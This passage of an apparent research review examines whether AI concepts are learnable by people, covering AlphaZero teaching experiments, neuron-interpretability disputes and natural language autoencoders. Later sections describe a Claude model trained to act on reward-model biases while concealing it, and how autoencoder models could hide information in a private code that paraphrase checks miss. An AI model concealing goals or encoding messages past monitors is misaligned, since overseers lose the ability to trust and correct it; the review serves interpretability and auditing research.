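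Each grandmaster saw 36 to 48 puzzles, but that total counts the puzzles they studied twice. Their scores depend on 12 or 16 puzzles before the teaching and the same number after it:

| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +16 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 | +6 |

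(The journal's table gives the last score as 7 of 15, but the reported rise of 6 points fits 7 of 16.) Together the grandmasters improved from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. They did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, equally well on 3 and worse on 2.

On the concept that Schut and colleagues describe in most detail, a grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two. In one early puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moved it further forward, to tempt Black into chasing it away with a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The only lasting difference was that Black's pawn had moved one square, which weakened Black's king. In one continuation, White later gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight, which players normally count as losing 9 points to gain 6. This leaves White with a better position if the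 pawn has moved, but a lost one otherwise.

In another early puzzle, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move to prepare a pawn push near its own king, which players usually avoid. The grandmaster missed this too, and later called the pawn push "not natural". After the teaching, the same grandmaster found a bishop move in a new puzzle that forced a rook onto a passive square before White attacked on the other side of the board. In another, the grandmaster found a bishop move that prevented an important pawn advance.

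Schut and colleagues describe the concept as improving one's own pieces while exploiting the opponent's weaknesses and limiting what the opponent can do. Strong players know each of these ideas separately. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't clear exactly what the puzzles have in common, so the grandmaster may have learned a concept that nobody can yet describe well.

The 2023 preprint also describes a concept that a grandmaster didn't seem to learn. It involves playing for space and active pieces while a pawn behind. In an early puzzle, the grandmaster found AlphaZero's first move but missed an important follow-up with the queen. In a later one, the grandmaster rejected AlphaZero's move because Black could reply with a rook move that kept the extra pawn. AlphaZero's calculations showed that the rook would be badly placed there.

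This failure is weak evidence that the concept is beyond people. The grandmaster knew about both space and extra pawns, but gave them different weights from AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues suggest that learning the concept may take more examples, and the grandmasters had limited time. In the final test, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another, which counted as a wrong answer.

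### What the grandmasters may have learned

The study had no control group, so the scores can't show whether the grandmasters learned these particular concepts. After seeing a dozen surprising solutions, they may have looked harder for surprising moves. Schut acknowledges that the study never tested them on a concept they hadn't studied. If they had improved as much on that concept, the cause would probably have been a general change in how they approached the puzzles. Schut argues that top players already work with chess programs regularly, so a few more examples might not change their general approach much. That is reasonable, but testing them on puzzles from an unstudied concept would have been better evidence.

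At least one participant already knew AlphaZero's style well. The preprint's acknowledgements list the four grandmasters, and one of them, Vladimir Kramnik, co-wrote the earlier study with McGrath and colleagues, for which he analysed games between versions of AlphaZero.

The study is also small. If the teaching had no effect, and each of the 10 concepts whose scores changed was equally likely to go up or down, at least 8 would go up about 5 per cent of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but their counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is probably still real, but much less certain than they report. They call the study a proof of concept, which seems right.

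Scoring answers by AlphaZero's move can also misjudge whether a player understands the concept, because the player could find the move for a different reason, or understand the concept and prefer another good move. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a more direct test, in which people predict whether a concept is present in a new position. With AlphaZero, researchers could show a grandmaster two lines of play, ask which has more of the concept, and calculate the right answer from the concept's direction, which they already have.

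Even perfect scores couldn't show what share of AlphaZero's concepts people can learn, because the filters had already selected concepts that were easy to teach to a network. To estimate that share, researchers would need to try to teach people a random sample of AlphaZero's concepts, including any that the student network failed to learn.

It is also hard to tell whether a surprising plan comes from a new concept or from calculation. AlphaZero's solutions came from its network and its search together. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* recounts that in 1997 the chess program Deep Blue surprised the world champion Garry Kasparov so much that he accused its makers of cheating. Yet Deep Blue relied largely on chess knowledge that experts had programmed and an enormous amount of search. The grandmasters' surprise is therefore only weak evidence that AlphaZero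 has concepts they lack.

Hewitt and colleagues conclude that the concepts were "alien, but learnable". The study provides better evidence that they were learnable than that they were alien. Very strong players seem able to learn to find some plans they would otherwise miss, but the examples look more like unusual combinations and weightings of known ideas than wholly new ones. An automated explainer that listed the familiar ideas but not how they were combined would still leave out what the grandmasters had missed.

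### Does the result extend beyond standard chess?

A concept that works in standard chess may depend on the kinds of position common there. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) points out that Schut and colleagues studied only standard chess. It examines a different network, which plays at grandmaster level without search but falls towards amateur level in Chess960, a version of the game that shuffles the pieces' starting squares. This doesn't show that AlphaZero's concepts would fail there too, but testing them in Chess960 would help separate general ideas from patterns that fit only familiar positions.

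Go provides evidence on a much larger scale, but without access to the programs' internal concepts. When AlphaGo played Move 37 against Lee Sedol, it estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person would play it. After losing to a later version in 2017, the top-ranked player Ke Jie said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". A few months later, AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing itself, beat that version by 89 games to 11.

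*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes research that replayed 300 years of human games through a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. Human moves matched the program's more and more often over that period, with a steep rise after such a program became public in 2017. Nobody could have been copying a machine during the earlier, slower rise, which suggests that people were already moving towards the same way of playing, as the natural abstraction hypothesis would predict.

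The steep rise after 2017 is weaker evidence that people learned new concepts, because a player can memorise an opening without understanding it. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* cites research that found better moves and many more new openings in human games between 2018 and 2021. Copying alone wouldn't easily explain the new openings, though players may have found some by testing ideas on a program at home.

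No person has passed a Go rating of 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. By the usual rating formula, a player rated 3,900 would win about 6 games in 10,000 against it. Some of this gap may come from concepts that people haven't learned, but some comes from search, and we can't tell from ratings how much each contributes.

Language models might eventually explain such programs to people, but they aren't yet reliable at it. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) tested eight language models on explaining why a chess program prefers one move to another, and found that they often relied on surface observations. It also introduced a method that finds reusable ideas and uses them to explain moves in words. The method's score measures how well those ideas separate good positions from bad ones, not whether the program uses them. An explanation could therefore score well and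 teach people useful chess without describing the program's own concepts.

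## Tests of whether networks become harder to explain as they improve

The chess experiments examined only one very strong network, but researchers need a range of models to test Olah's curve, in which models become easier to interpret up to about human level and then harder. They also need a way to score how easily people or AI systems can explain each model. Two studies did this in 2023, and neither found that larger models were easier to explain. In 2026, researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and at Anthropic argued that the field had misjudged neurons and that most of them are readable.

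### People judging units in image models

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) had more than 1,900 online workers predict the behaviour of single units in nine image classifiers. For each unit, a worker saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. Random guessing would be right half the time.

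The classifiers had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters and were trained on between 1 million and 400 million images. Workers were right about 80 per cent of the time for all of them, though slightly less often for the newest designs than for the oldest, GoogLeNet. GoogLeNet is another name for InceptionV1, the network Olah had considered unusually interpretable. The classifiers' accuracy ranged from about 60 to 85 per cent, but neither the more accurate ones nor those whose decisions were most like people's were easier to predict.

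The 80 per cent figure overstates how well the workers understood the units, because the two new images came from the extremes of each unit's range. When Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two of the classifiers with slightly less extreme images, from around the 99th percentile of activation, the workers' accuracy dropped sharply. It fell almost to chance when the reference images were synthetic ones designed to excite the unit. The workers had learned what excites a unit most, but this told them little about how it responds to more ordinary images.

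These results are evidence against a steady rise in interpretability, but they can't be used to test the later fall, because all nine classifiers learned to assign labels that people had chosen and none was far better than people at the task. A flat line is also roughly what one would expect near the top of Olah's curve.

### GPT-4 labelling smaller language models

OpenAI's 2023 study, which introduced the labelling loop, also found that GPT-4's labels scored worse on larger subject models, possibly because later layers are harder to explain. In *Automated Interpretability*, their class notes on the study, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) write that the scores "plummet" as the subject model grows. Even in GPT-2, only a little over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had a label that scored at least 0.8.

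This can't be a sign of superhuman concepts, since the models being explained were far weaker than both GPT-4 and people. It could be the first drop in Olah's curve, where models have only confused approximations of concepts. Or neurons may have been the wrong thing to label. In one layer of GPT-2, the average neuron scored 0.147 on a test that mixed strongly activating passages with random ones. OpenAI's researchers then started from random directions and alternated between labeling each one and adjusting it to fit its label better. The resulting directions scored 0.718 on average. So the layer contains directions GPT-4 can describe, but because these were chosen for their scores, the network may not use them.

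*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether a neuron activated on all and only the texts that fitted GPT-4's label for it, and whether changing the neuron changed how its network handled that concept. Even for the labels with the highest confidence scores, error rates were high and changing the neuron had little effect.

### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

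A network with random weights has learned no concepts, so a good measure of interpretability should give it a low score. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers of similar size and trained sparse autoencoders on the resulting activations. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters labelled 100 features from each autoencoder, then judged whether highlighted tokens fitted the labels.

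Labels for random networks often scored about as well as those for trained ones. The gap between the two was clear in the smallest models and narrowed in larger ones. As a further control, Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random input vector every time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance.

That control helps explain the result. In an ordinary network, even one with random weights, the word "cat" starts as the same vector every time. Suppose an input is a sum of a few directions:

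x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂

Multiplying it by a matrix of random weights *W* gives

Wx = z₁(Wd₁) + z₂(Wd₂)

The strengths are the same in the new directions, so an autoencoder can still find a feature that responds to "cat", and the label "the word cat" is correct and scores well. Real networks do more than multiply by matrices, but Heap and colleagues found in small simulations that the other steps may preserve this structure or even sharpen it.

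To see whether features were about single words or something more abstract, they measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens:

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

Here *pₜ* is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token *t*. A feature that responds only to "cat" has *H* = 0 bits, while one that responds equally to eight different tokens has *H* = 3. *H* grew from layer to layer in trained networks, but in random networks it was usually lower and didn't grow. The trained features were more abstract, but the label scores hardly reflected the difference.

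So a high score shows that a label predicts where a feature activates, not that the network learned anything interesting. How scores change with model size is even harder to interpret. In Heap and colleagues' results, scores rose with model size in both trained and random networks, perhaps because larger models had larger autoencoders with more specific features. Someone who plotted only the trained models might have concluded that better models were easier to understand. Heap and colleagues also cite work on chess in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones, so their results don't show that autoencoders are useless.

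### The case that neurons were readable all along

Cammarata started OpenAI's labelling project and worked with Olah on the early evidence for superposition. Cammarata argued in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread that evidence, but described the essay as informal and a working hypothesis.

Its clearest result is about InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, and researchers blamed superposition. Cammarata blames design flaws that kept the deep layers from learning properly, and says weak tools made the problem worse. When Cammarata retrained the network using design improvements found since then, at the same size and on the same data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret.

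Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly interpretable. A small version might have one neuron for many kinds of cars, while a large version had separate neurons for specific kinds. If superposition were the main factor, a small network should instead have combined unrelated things in the same neuron.

One of the best-known examples of a muddled neuron responded to both cats and cars. According to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both. If so, researchers failed for years to recognise a familiar concept, which is a good reason not to treat an unexplained neuron as evidence of an alien concept. Other neurons seem to have come to detect more things by association. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect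 "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

In a language model, each of these neurons computes one number, *a*, from the incoming activation and adds that multiple of a fixed direction, *w*, to the activation that continues through the network:

h → h + a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + …

The number can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate "pole". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar findings in models with up to trillions of parameters.

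The 2023 project found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The subjects, the tools and the definition of "interpretable" have all changed since then, so the increase to 90 per cent doesn't measure an improvement in the models. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90 per cent figure depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper that Cammarata co-authored, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, more systematically. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations to zero in the parts of the network they studied raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 per cent. AI agents then wrote descriptions of neurons. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that would activate the neuron from random text with 95 per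 cent accuracy. Replacing a neuron's strong activations with simulated ones recovered 73 per cent of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron. Agents could also use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The last two results are more impressive, because writing a new text that activates a neuron more than any of 10 billion tokens takes a fairly good idea of what the neuron responds to. Telling passages that activate a neuron from random text is easier. "Words about money" did almost perfectly on that kind of test as a label for a feature about borrowing.

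### Separate evidence from Anthropic

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked mainly at what a neuron adds to the model's computation rather than what activates it. They translated each neuron's fixed direction into words with the J-lens, which estimates how a change at one layer would affect what the model is ready to output. They also switched neurons off and moved their outputs to other layers.

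In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1 per cent of the time. Moving its output to most other layers also left its meaning roughly the same. Changing a fact usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

Whether a neuron seems to mix unrelated concepts can depend on whether it is judged by its inputs or its output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for a question about a password-cracking program and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it pushes the model's output toward "John", since the program is John the Ripper. An automated description of what activates the neuron didn't mention John. So OpenAI's low scores and Shone and Dunlap's low rate of mixed concepts could both be right, because they measure different things.

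Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide some other independent support in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They found that neurons are as sparse a set of units as autoencoder features, so tracing a model's answer back through neurons needn't involve more parts than tracing it through features. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests how readable neurons could fit with the earlier evidence for superposition. Linsefors thinks models compress many features into the activation that passes between layers, where space is short, but not into the neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. On that view, neurons could be readable even if whole activations still had to be separated into features.

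Neurons also seem to have practical uses. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons usually did better than keyword searches but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering a model, they worked about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models.

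### How far the neuron results reach

Newsroom America reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of a top model's workings. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also disputes Cammarata's claim, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean Says the Researcher* (2026). Hilton's estimate and Cammarata's 90 per cent aren't necessarily in conflict, since someone could understand every word in a contract without knowing what it commits them to.

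Weak activations are a more specific worry. The results from Tigges and colleagues apply mostly to the strongest few per cent of a neuron's activations, and they found that the weaker an activation is, the less precisely they could describe it. Zimmermann and colleagues found the same pattern in 2023, when workers did much worse on images that were only slightly less extreme. A similar worry arose with an earlier Anthropic design that made neurons look cleaner. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* recounts that Anthropic's researchers came to believe an extra step in the design may have let superposition be "smuggled through in smaller activations".

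Tigges and colleagues answer that weak activations matter little to the model's predictions. That seems right on average. If the original loss were 2 (in natural-log units), a 2.9 per cent rise would lower the probability of the correct token by about 6 per cent in a typical case. But the average rise can be small even when the effects on a few tokens are large, so a concept that matters only in rare, difficult cases would hardly change it.

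The choice of text also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that interpretability is supposed to help with situations nobody has seen yet, and asks how well the neuron descriptions work on gibberish, malicious prompts, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. The last case is especially relevant to unfamiliar concepts. If a prompt contains observations from a randomly generated process, the model may have to form a distinction that was in none of its training text, and the explainer won't have seen it either.

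Some evidence about neurons is unfavourable, even in image models. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that neurons explained AlexNet less completely and less clearly than principal components, the directions along which a network's activations vary most. AlexNet is an old design, so the finding is compatible with Cammarata's view that newer designs are cleaner, but it means that not every trained network has readable neurons.

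### Readable parts in longer explanations

An explanation with more parts can be harder to follow, even if every neuron has a good label. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured this in 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The test finds how many of its most active neurons each model must keep on each token to limit the rise in its loss to 2.9 per cent, the figure from Tigges and colleagues' paper.

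Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed went up. The same happened in all four families of ordinary, "dense" models:

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
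| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

If each neuron had a ten-word label, a full account of how the largest Gemma model processed one token would be nearly 3 million words long. No one could take that in, even if every label were in plain English. A concept built from so many familiar parts could be impossible for anyone to understand, even if no single neuron looked strange.

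The count probably exaggerates the problem for someone with a specific question, who needs only the neurons that affect one answer. Arora and colleagues found that such circuits can be sparse, which is encouraging. Part of the increase may also come from the test, because larger models generally start with a lower loss, so 2.9 per cent of that loss is a smaller allowance.

inneratom-ai also found that Tigges and colleagues' model is less sparse than it first appears. It is a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few of its many blocks of neurons, and one further block handles every token. Tigges and colleagues left that shared block untouched. When inneratom-ai counted it, the model was keeping about 18 per cent of its active neurons under their rule instead of 7.8 per cent. Ranking all the neurons together brought the share it needed down to 12 per cent.

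These measurements are the closest thing so far to a test of whether larger modern language models are harder to explain. They suggest that as models grow, individual parts could stay readable while complete explanations get longer.

### Can a weaker explainer interpret a stronger subject?

If developers don't trust their most capable model, they can't rely on it to explain itself, so they may need a weaker model to explain it. None of the studies above tests this arrangement directly. OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain GPT-2, Heap and colleagues used a model with 70 billion parameters to explain ones with at most 6.9 billion, and Shone and Dunlap had a Claude agent pick out neurons in open models. Cammarata's claim about models with trillions of parameters comes closer, but the companion paper's detailed tests used a much smaller model.

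A weaker explainer may still be able to explain much of a more capable subject, because labelling a neuron is often easier than doing the task the neuron helps with. For example, an explainer could notice that a neuron adds "John" even if it couldn't answer either question about John. It can also test its label by switching the neuron off or writing new texts, and those tests work however capable the subject is.

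OpenAI's trends are less encouraging. Explanation scores rose only slowly as the explainer model improved, and they fell steeply as the subject model grew. Even GPT-4's explanations were worse than people's. If both trends continued, an explainer that improved at the same pace as its subject would fall further behind. But the trends come from old models, and from labels based only on what activates a neuron. If Cammarata is right about the causes of messy neurons, much of the drop in scores for larger models may have come from those models' designs and the labeling tools.

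Researchers could test the claim with concepts that people know and the explainer doesn't. They could train a small explainer on text with all mention of a field such as organic chemistry removed, then have it label neurons in a model trained on that field. Chemists could then check the labels. If they could recognise the concepts, that would be good evidence that an explainer can describe a concept it started without. If the labels were vague but still scored well, the scores would be a poor guide to how well explainers describe stronger subject models.

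Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that over the past year Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from decomposing models into interpretable parts towards research with more immediate uses in safety, such as catching misbehaviour that isn't stated in a model's output. This is partly out of concern that more capable models do more of their reasoning internally. Readable neurons would help with this, but only if their labels capture the reasoning that matters.

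### Neurons that nobody can name

The models in these studies learned from human pictures and text, so one would expect them to use human concepts. The studies count a neuron as interpretable if a person or a language model can say what it does. High rates of interpretable neurons are therefore good evidence that these models use many human concepts, but much weaker evidence that they use few concepts people lack.

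Unfamiliar concepts could be among the neurons that nobody understands yet. In a model with a million neurons, and so two million poles, Cammarata's 2 to 4 per cent of unexplained poles would be 40,000 to 80,000. Most of these may well be like the cat and car neuron, with an ordinary explanation that nobody has spotted. But a few thousand could represent new concepts without changing the overall percentage.

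Concepts that people lack could also be hidden among the neurons with labels. As Cammarata's image models grew, neurons for particular kinds of car replaced a general car neuron. People can name or describe many kinds of car, but a label like "a kind of car" would remain true of a neuron however subtle its distinction became. To find out whether the distinction was new, an auditor would have to test the neuron on pairs of very similar cars, but most of the tests above use strongly activating examples or random text.

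The J-lens has a related limit, because its output is a list of words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced it as a way to find the concepts a model is ready to put into words. They say these concepts sit on top of a much larger volume of automatic processing. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version that discards groups of activations with poor readouts and filters out words that seem spurious. This makes the results more reliable for familiar concepts, but a poor readout may be the only sign of a concept that has no word.

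A network like AlphaZero would be a better subject for this question. Most of the patterns in its later layers remain unexplained, but researchers once had the same trouble with the last layer of InceptionV1, which Cammarata traced to that network's design. Retraining a chess network with similar design improvements and auditing its neurons again would show whether its later layers become readable too. If they didn't, the patterns that remained unexplained would be good candidates to try teaching to grandmasters.

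## Experiments that translate a language model's internal states into words

Someone who has labels for a model's neurons still has to combine them to explain what the model is doing. Two methods from 2026 start from a whole activation and describe it in words directly. Natural language autoencoders write several sentences about it, while the Jacobian lens (the J-lens that Shone and Dunlap used on neurons) lists the words that the model is ready to output. Both methods leave part of the activation untranslated, where one might expect to find a concept that has no word.

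### From an activation to text and back

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained natural language autoencoders for several of Anthropic's Claude models. Each autoencoder consists of two language models that start as copies of the Claude model being studied. The researchers replace a word in the prompt of one copy, the verbalizer, with an activation, and the verbalizer writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The other copy, the reconstructor, receives only this description and is trained to reproduce the original activation.

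If *h* is the activation, *z* is the description and *R*(*z*) is the reconstruction, training tries to make the average squared error as small as possible:

‖h − R(z)‖² = (h₁ − R(z)₁)² + (h₂ − R(z)₂)² + …

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained, where 1 is perfect. McGrath and colleagues used the same score for their chess probes.

The formula doesn't require the description to be readable, or to be about the activation in any ordinary sense. An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never been given an activation from a middle layer in place of a word. The researchers therefore gave both models some initial training. They cut passages off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model must be "thinking about" at each point to predict the next words. Then they trained the verbalizer to produce Claude's answers from the activations,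 and the reconstructor to produce the activations from Claude's answers. This typically gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4.

In the main stage of training, the verbalizer writes descriptions and earns more reward when the reconstruction is more accurate, while the reconstructor learns from the same descriptions. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from writing unreadable text. The finished autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8.

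Human concepts enter this method through the warm start. Claude saw only the passages, not the activations, so its answers were guesses in ordinary English about what would be important to a model. The main stage can change what the verbalizer writes, but it starts from those guesses.

### Editing an explanation to change a rhyme

To find out whether the descriptions have anything to do with what a model does, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited one. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which the model usually completed with a line ending in "rabbit". The description of its activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and took the difference:

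d = R(edited description) − R(original description)

They then added this direction to the model's activation at that one token. When they added enough of it, no lines ended in "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

Because the edited description contained the word "mouse", the edit may just have made the model more likely to say "mouse". Another experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions included a note showing that even numbers would earn a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting direction, odd numbers became more common. The edit didn't name any number,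 so it seems to have changed something the model was using to choose. However, the setup was fragile, and the researchers apparently couldn't reproduce the original behaviour through Anthropic's public service.

Edits like these are the best evidence that a verbalizer's words mean what they appear to mean, because they test a word by its effect on the subject. To plan such an edit, someone has to know what effect to expect, which is easy for "mouse" but impossible for a distinction that people have never drawn.

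### Auditing a model with a hidden motive

The autoencoders also helped in a more realistic task. Researchers had earlier trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to pursue a hidden aim. Its training text included documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, the systems that grade a model's responses during training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and conceal that it was doing so.

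Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to find the root cause of the model's odd behaviour. Agents that could talk to the model and read its activations through an autoencoder sometimes succeeded without seeing any of the training data. Typically, the agent asked for something like a recipe, noticed chocolate in the answer, and found a description of it as a known reward-model bias. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. They had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

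This success depended on several choices. The verbalizer started as a copy of the model under audit, so it had already learned about the fictional study. Explanations from an autoencoder trained on a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models. The autoencoder helped agents that could search all of the model's training data, but not those limited to the first part, which contained the invented documents. The agents limited to the first part usually found the documents quickly by searching.

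The method has also led researchers to a flaw in training data that nobody had planted. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, and in one case the descriptions referred to Russian well before the model began to write in it. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated response, and later found such examples.

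Both cases involve familiar concepts. The hidden motive came from English documents, and people already know what Russian is. The cases show that a verbalizer can reveal something the subject leaves unsaid, which is useful for safety, but the subject could have said it in plain words.

### Accurate reconstructions from false explanations

A good reconstruction may not mean that the description is right. Researchers on the Alignment Forum tested this by changing what Claude wrote for the warm start. They used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and a fifth as many documents as the standard setup.

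In the mildest version, the researchers added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every one of Claude's explanations. The main stage of training removed it within 100 steps. They also had Claude work a love of Carthage into the explanations themselves. After 200 steps, only 0.6 per cent of the verbalizer's descriptions still mentioned Carthage. Descriptions have a length limit, so words that carry no information about the activation waste space.

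False statements were much harder to remove. The researchers asked Claude for explanations that were related to each passage but false. They trained one autoencoder on these and another on normal explanations, then had a later Claude model judge the claims each verbalizer made.

| Warm start | Reconstruction score before and after the main stage | Plausible claims before and after |
|---|---|---|
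| Normal explanations | 0.61 → 0.70 | 21% → 7.6% |
| False explanations | 0.33 → 0.68 | 0.08% → 0.7% |

A claim is plausible here if it is true of the passage. The autoencoder that started from false explanations ended with nearly the same reconstruction score as the normal one, although 99.3 per cent of its claims were implausible. The normal autoencoder's claims also became less plausible during training, while its score rose. An implausible claim could in principle describe the model's internal state correctly, but it's hard to see why a passage about baking would make a model represent dogs.

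Larger autoencoders do better. The forum researchers report that, in descriptions from Anthropic's Opus 4.6 version, 64 per cent of claims about a passage's themes were plausible, compared with 28 per cent of claims about particular people or things and 24 per cent of claims about details. Yet that version's reconstruction score was only 0.61, lower than the final score of either autoencoder in the table. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several nearby tokens, which were more often true.

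The high scores probably come mostly from a few true words. Even when Claude was supposed to be writing falsehoods, it almost always quoted the end of the passage correctly, and the verbalizer learned to do the same. The forum researchers trained another autoencoder only on the paragraph about the last token, and it scored 0.67. Most of the reconstruction score in this small model therefore seems to reflect what word the model has just read and what kind of word should follow, and a description could get both right while being wrong about everything else.

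The other possible reason is that false claims can be informative if they are false in a consistent way. Suppose there are just two kinds of passage, equally common, and the two models could use either of these sets of descriptions:

| Passage | Activation | Correct description | Swapped description | Reconstruction from either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About dogs | (1, 0) | "about dogs" | "about baking" | (0.8, 0.2) |
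| About baking | (0, 1) | "about baking" | "about dogs" | (0.2, 0.8) |

In both cases the squared error is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. The average activation is (0.5, 0.5), and its squared distance from each activation is 0.5, so the score is 1 − 0.08/0.5 = 0.84. The reconstructor gets this score because it has learned to map "about baking" to the activation for dogs.

The same thing works for any number of descriptions. Let *V* be the verbalizer and let *s* be a rule that exchanges descriptions in pairs. If the new verbalizer writes *s*(*V*(*h*)) and the new reconstructor undoes the exchange before reading, the result is

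R(s(s(V(h)))) = R(V(h))

so the reconstruction hasn't changed at all. Reconstruction rewards the two models for agreeing on a code, and English as people use it is only one of the codes available. Christiano and colleagues' reporters had a similar problem, since their training examples couldn't distinguish an honest translator from one that simulated a person. Here the warm start decides which code the models begin with, and the reward gives them little reason to leave it, whether it is honest or not.

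### Testing for a private code

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues knew the models might develop a private code. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled while the score rose, as one would expect if the models were hiding information in the wording. To test the finished autoencoders, they paraphrased the descriptions, reordered their points, or translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. The score fell only slightly each time, and the drop didn't grow during training. Replacing the descriptions with shorter summaries lowered the score much more, but this also removed information.

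These tests are good at detecting a code that depends on the exact words or their order. They wouldn't detect the swap in the table, because "about baking" still means baking when translated into French, and the reconstructor would still take it to mean dogs. To detect a swap of meanings, someone has to compare the descriptions with the passages, or edit the descriptions and see what the subject does. Both checks work only for concepts that people already have.

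Suppose a subject used a concept that has no word. The verbalizer might describe it at length or name the nearest familiar concept. It might also use an existing phrase, such as "formal academic tone", every time the unfamiliar concept was active. The reconstructor would learn what the phrase stood for, and the score would improve. This would still work if the description were paraphrased or translated, and a human reader would probably take the phrase for a slightly inaccurate remark about style.

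### How the Jacobian lens works

The Jacobian lens avoids some of these problems because Gurnee and colleagues calculate it from the subject itself instead of training a model to write the explanation. A language model's last step is to score every token in its vocabulary by multiplying the final activation by a matrix *W*, which has one row for each token. An older method, the logit lens, applies *W* directly to an activation from a middle layer. It works poorly in earlier layers because the model represents things differently there.

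The Jacobian lens first converts the activation into the form used at the end of the model, with a matrix *J* for each layer:

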